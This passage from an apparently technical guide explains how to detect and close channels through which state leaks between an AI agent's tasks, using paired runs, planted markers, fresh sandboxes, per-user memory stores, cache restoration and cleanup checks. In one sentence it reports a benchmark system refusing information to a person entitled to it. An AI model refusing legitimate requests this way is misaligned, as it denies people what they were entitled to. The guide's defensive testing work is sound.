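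The comparison doesn't show whether Monday's content caused the failures or any earlier task would have done the same. A third set of runs can test this by having the agent first do an unrelated task of similar length, such as drafting a delivery notice. If B then fails about 4 per cent of the time, the content of A is the likely cause. Zhang and Yang used neutral tokens for the same purpose.

Another useful check is to run B before A. B should then fail as often as it does in the clean runs, since A hasn't happened yet. A higher rate means the reset is incomplete. The swapped runs also show whether B affects A, which matters if the shop runs both jobs every day.

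To find the channel, the team can repeat the test, resetting one kind of state between A and B each time. If clearing the files brings the failures back down and clearing the memory store doesn't, the cause is probably in the files. With 50 runs for each of the six channels, this takes 300 more runs of both tasks, so it is worth looking first for evidence that is easier to get.

### Planting harmless markers

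A marker is a meaningless string that shouldn't occur anywhere else, such as "heron-4417-violet". The team puts one in task A and searches for it in everything connected with task B: the saved requests, tool arguments and results, memory store, files and final report. A single appearance proves that material crossed from task A to task B. If each place in task A has its own marker, such as one in an email and another in a settings file, a match also shows which route the material took.

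*Who Remembers What?* (2026) uses a more realistic version of this method. The study gives each simulated user a set of private facts and plants them in blandly named files in the agent's workspace, such as a half-completed loan application called "form.txt". It then measures how often the agent opens these files, and whether the planted facts appear in the trace passed to the memory software, in the user's own memory, or in another user's memory. Checking each stage shows where a leak began and helps identify the remedy, since a fact that reaches the trace but no memory store needs a different fix from one that reaches another user's memory.

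Markers only detect material that keeps its wording. A summary may drop "heron-4417-violet" but keep the instruction next to it. A marker in an abandoned branch could also influence the model through the server's cache without appearing in the request, as "red-canary" did. The paired test can detect such an influence because it measures the outcome, not the text.

### What no difference can hide

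If B had failed in 2 of 50 runs on both sides, the interval would still extend from about −8 to 8 points, so A could be causing several extra failures in every hundred runs. If no marker appears in 50 runs, the true rate of leaks could still be as high as about 6 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 runs without a leak.

More runs don't help if both sides have the same contamination. If the "clean" state already contains Monday's settings file, B will fail equally often with and without A. The replay study with random tool failures had a similar problem, since its restored copies matched one another but not the original run.

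The measured outcome may also be too coarse to reveal a hidden channel. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports one comparison of 6,000 runs in which behaviour differed from the baseline by about 5 per cent on average, but the success rate changed by no more than 0.35 percentage points. Some of the difference in behaviour may be noise, but a team that recorded only success would have had no reason to investigate. It helps to compare the agent's tool calls and their arguments as well.

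A model can also receive leftover state without acting on it. Three of Zhang and Yang's models had the rejected branch in their cache in all 27 of their cases but always chose the right recipient. Their behaviour might change with a different prompt or after further training. The shop should therefore repeat the test when it changes the model, even if nothing else has changed.

Some effects are delayed or depend on the task. Memory software may merge its notes overnight, so a test that runs task B straight after task A would miss the merged note's effect the next day. A test result for refund reports also doesn't cover stock orders.

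### Closing the channels and what it costs

A fresh sandbox for each task removes leftover files, changed packages, tool registrations and open logins at once. The harness starts a new container from a known image, copies in what the task needs, and deletes the container at the end. If starting a container takes 30 seconds and the team runs 40 jobs a day, the waiting adds up to 20 minutes a day. The delay would matter much more for a service with thousands of very short tasks. The agent also loses useful leftovers, such as downloaded libraries, unless they are part of the image. A fault in the image affects every task, so the team should build it from reviewed files and never save it from a finished run. A fresh sandbox doesn't clear anything kept in a memory store outside the container or on the model server.

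The safest way to store memory is to keep a separate store for each user. The next best is a filter inside the database query, so that the model never receives other people's records. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory software, attaches the agent's identifier to every search, logs the search, and limits it to 1,000 records. Someone who obtains an agent's identifier can still read everything that agent stored, because the first version doesn't limit the number of searches.

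Dividing the store by user isn't enough for the shop, where the same finance team may have requested both jobs. The harness also has to divide it by task and use the admission procedure for any fact that both tasks need. Access rules can also block legitimate work. In one example from *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for memory that several people share, a system with access rules refused a person entitled to the information. Other systems in the benchmark withheld a protected medical chart but confirmed its type in their reply, so the final answer needs a separate check.

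If users must share a store, the harness can clean each record before saving it. Yang and colleagues had a model remove local conventions from every interaction, or save nothing if it couldn't separate them from the useful content.

| Shared state | Contaminated runs without cleaning | With cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Slack conversations | 57% | 6% |
| eICU hospital database | 71% | 33% |
| MIMIC-III hospital database | 60% | 41% |

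Cleaning worked well for conversations but less well for the hospital agent, which also stored program code from earlier answers. The cleaner could delete the sentence "round costs to the nearest whole number" but leave the rounding function in the code, which the agent then copied. Conventions that shaped a whole program were the hardest to remove because no single line contained them. The study used only 34 conventions with three trials for each pair of tasks, so the exact percentages matter less than the gap between text and code.

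A cache's lookup key needs to include the owner and the task as well as the content of the request. This produces fewer matches, since two users who ask the same question can no longer share an answer. A team can exempt answers that are the same for everyone, such as a shop's opening hours.

The application has to restore the model server's cache whenever it rolls back the transcript. It can rebuild the cache from the remaining text, cut it back to the point before the rejected branch, or load a copy saved at that point. Each method prevented every wrong delivery in Zhang and Yang's tests. Restoring one session also takes much less processing time than emptying the whole cache. For a server with 64 customers, they estimate that restoring one session adds about 0.1 seconds, while emptying the cache adds 6.5 seconds in total. They extrapolated from measurements on prompts of up to 960 tokens,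 so the ratio is more reliable than the times. For a single session with a very long context, both methods take about 1.6 seconds because there are no other customers to affect.

Another remedy is to list each task's inputs before it runs. The list covers the files, tools, packages, memory records and accounts the task may use, with a hash for each file and for the code behind each tool name. The harness makes only these available and records the list in the trace. In the opening example, Monday's settings file would either be missing from Tuesday's sandbox or appear on the list with a changed hash. Someone has to maintain the list, because a task will stop when it needs something that isn't on it. This is practical for the shop's refund report, which uses the same few inputs every day. A research agent is harder to restrict because the files it will need can't be predicted, and logging every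 file it opens may be the best available compromise.

At the end of a task, a cleanup check compares the state with the list made at the start. It looks for new files, changed tool registrations, running programs and open logins, and searches for the markers. A report that deletion succeeded is not enough. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested five commercial agents with 732 conversations each, in which invented people disclosed personal details. Complete deletion greatly reduced later leaks, but all five agents still leaked something. The paired test also applies here, since an agent that learned a fact and then deleted it should behave like one that never learned it. Lin and colleagues describe a benchmark that makes this comparison.

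Thorough cleanup can remove a lot of useful memory when each note covers a long stretch of conversation. Lin and colleagues cite LinEra, a system that deletes everything derived from a deleted message. When each note summarised a whole session, deleting 1 per cent of the messages erased 73 per cent of the notes, and the agent's score on questions about the past fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When each note covered only four turns, the same deletion erased 3.8 per cent of the notes, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7.
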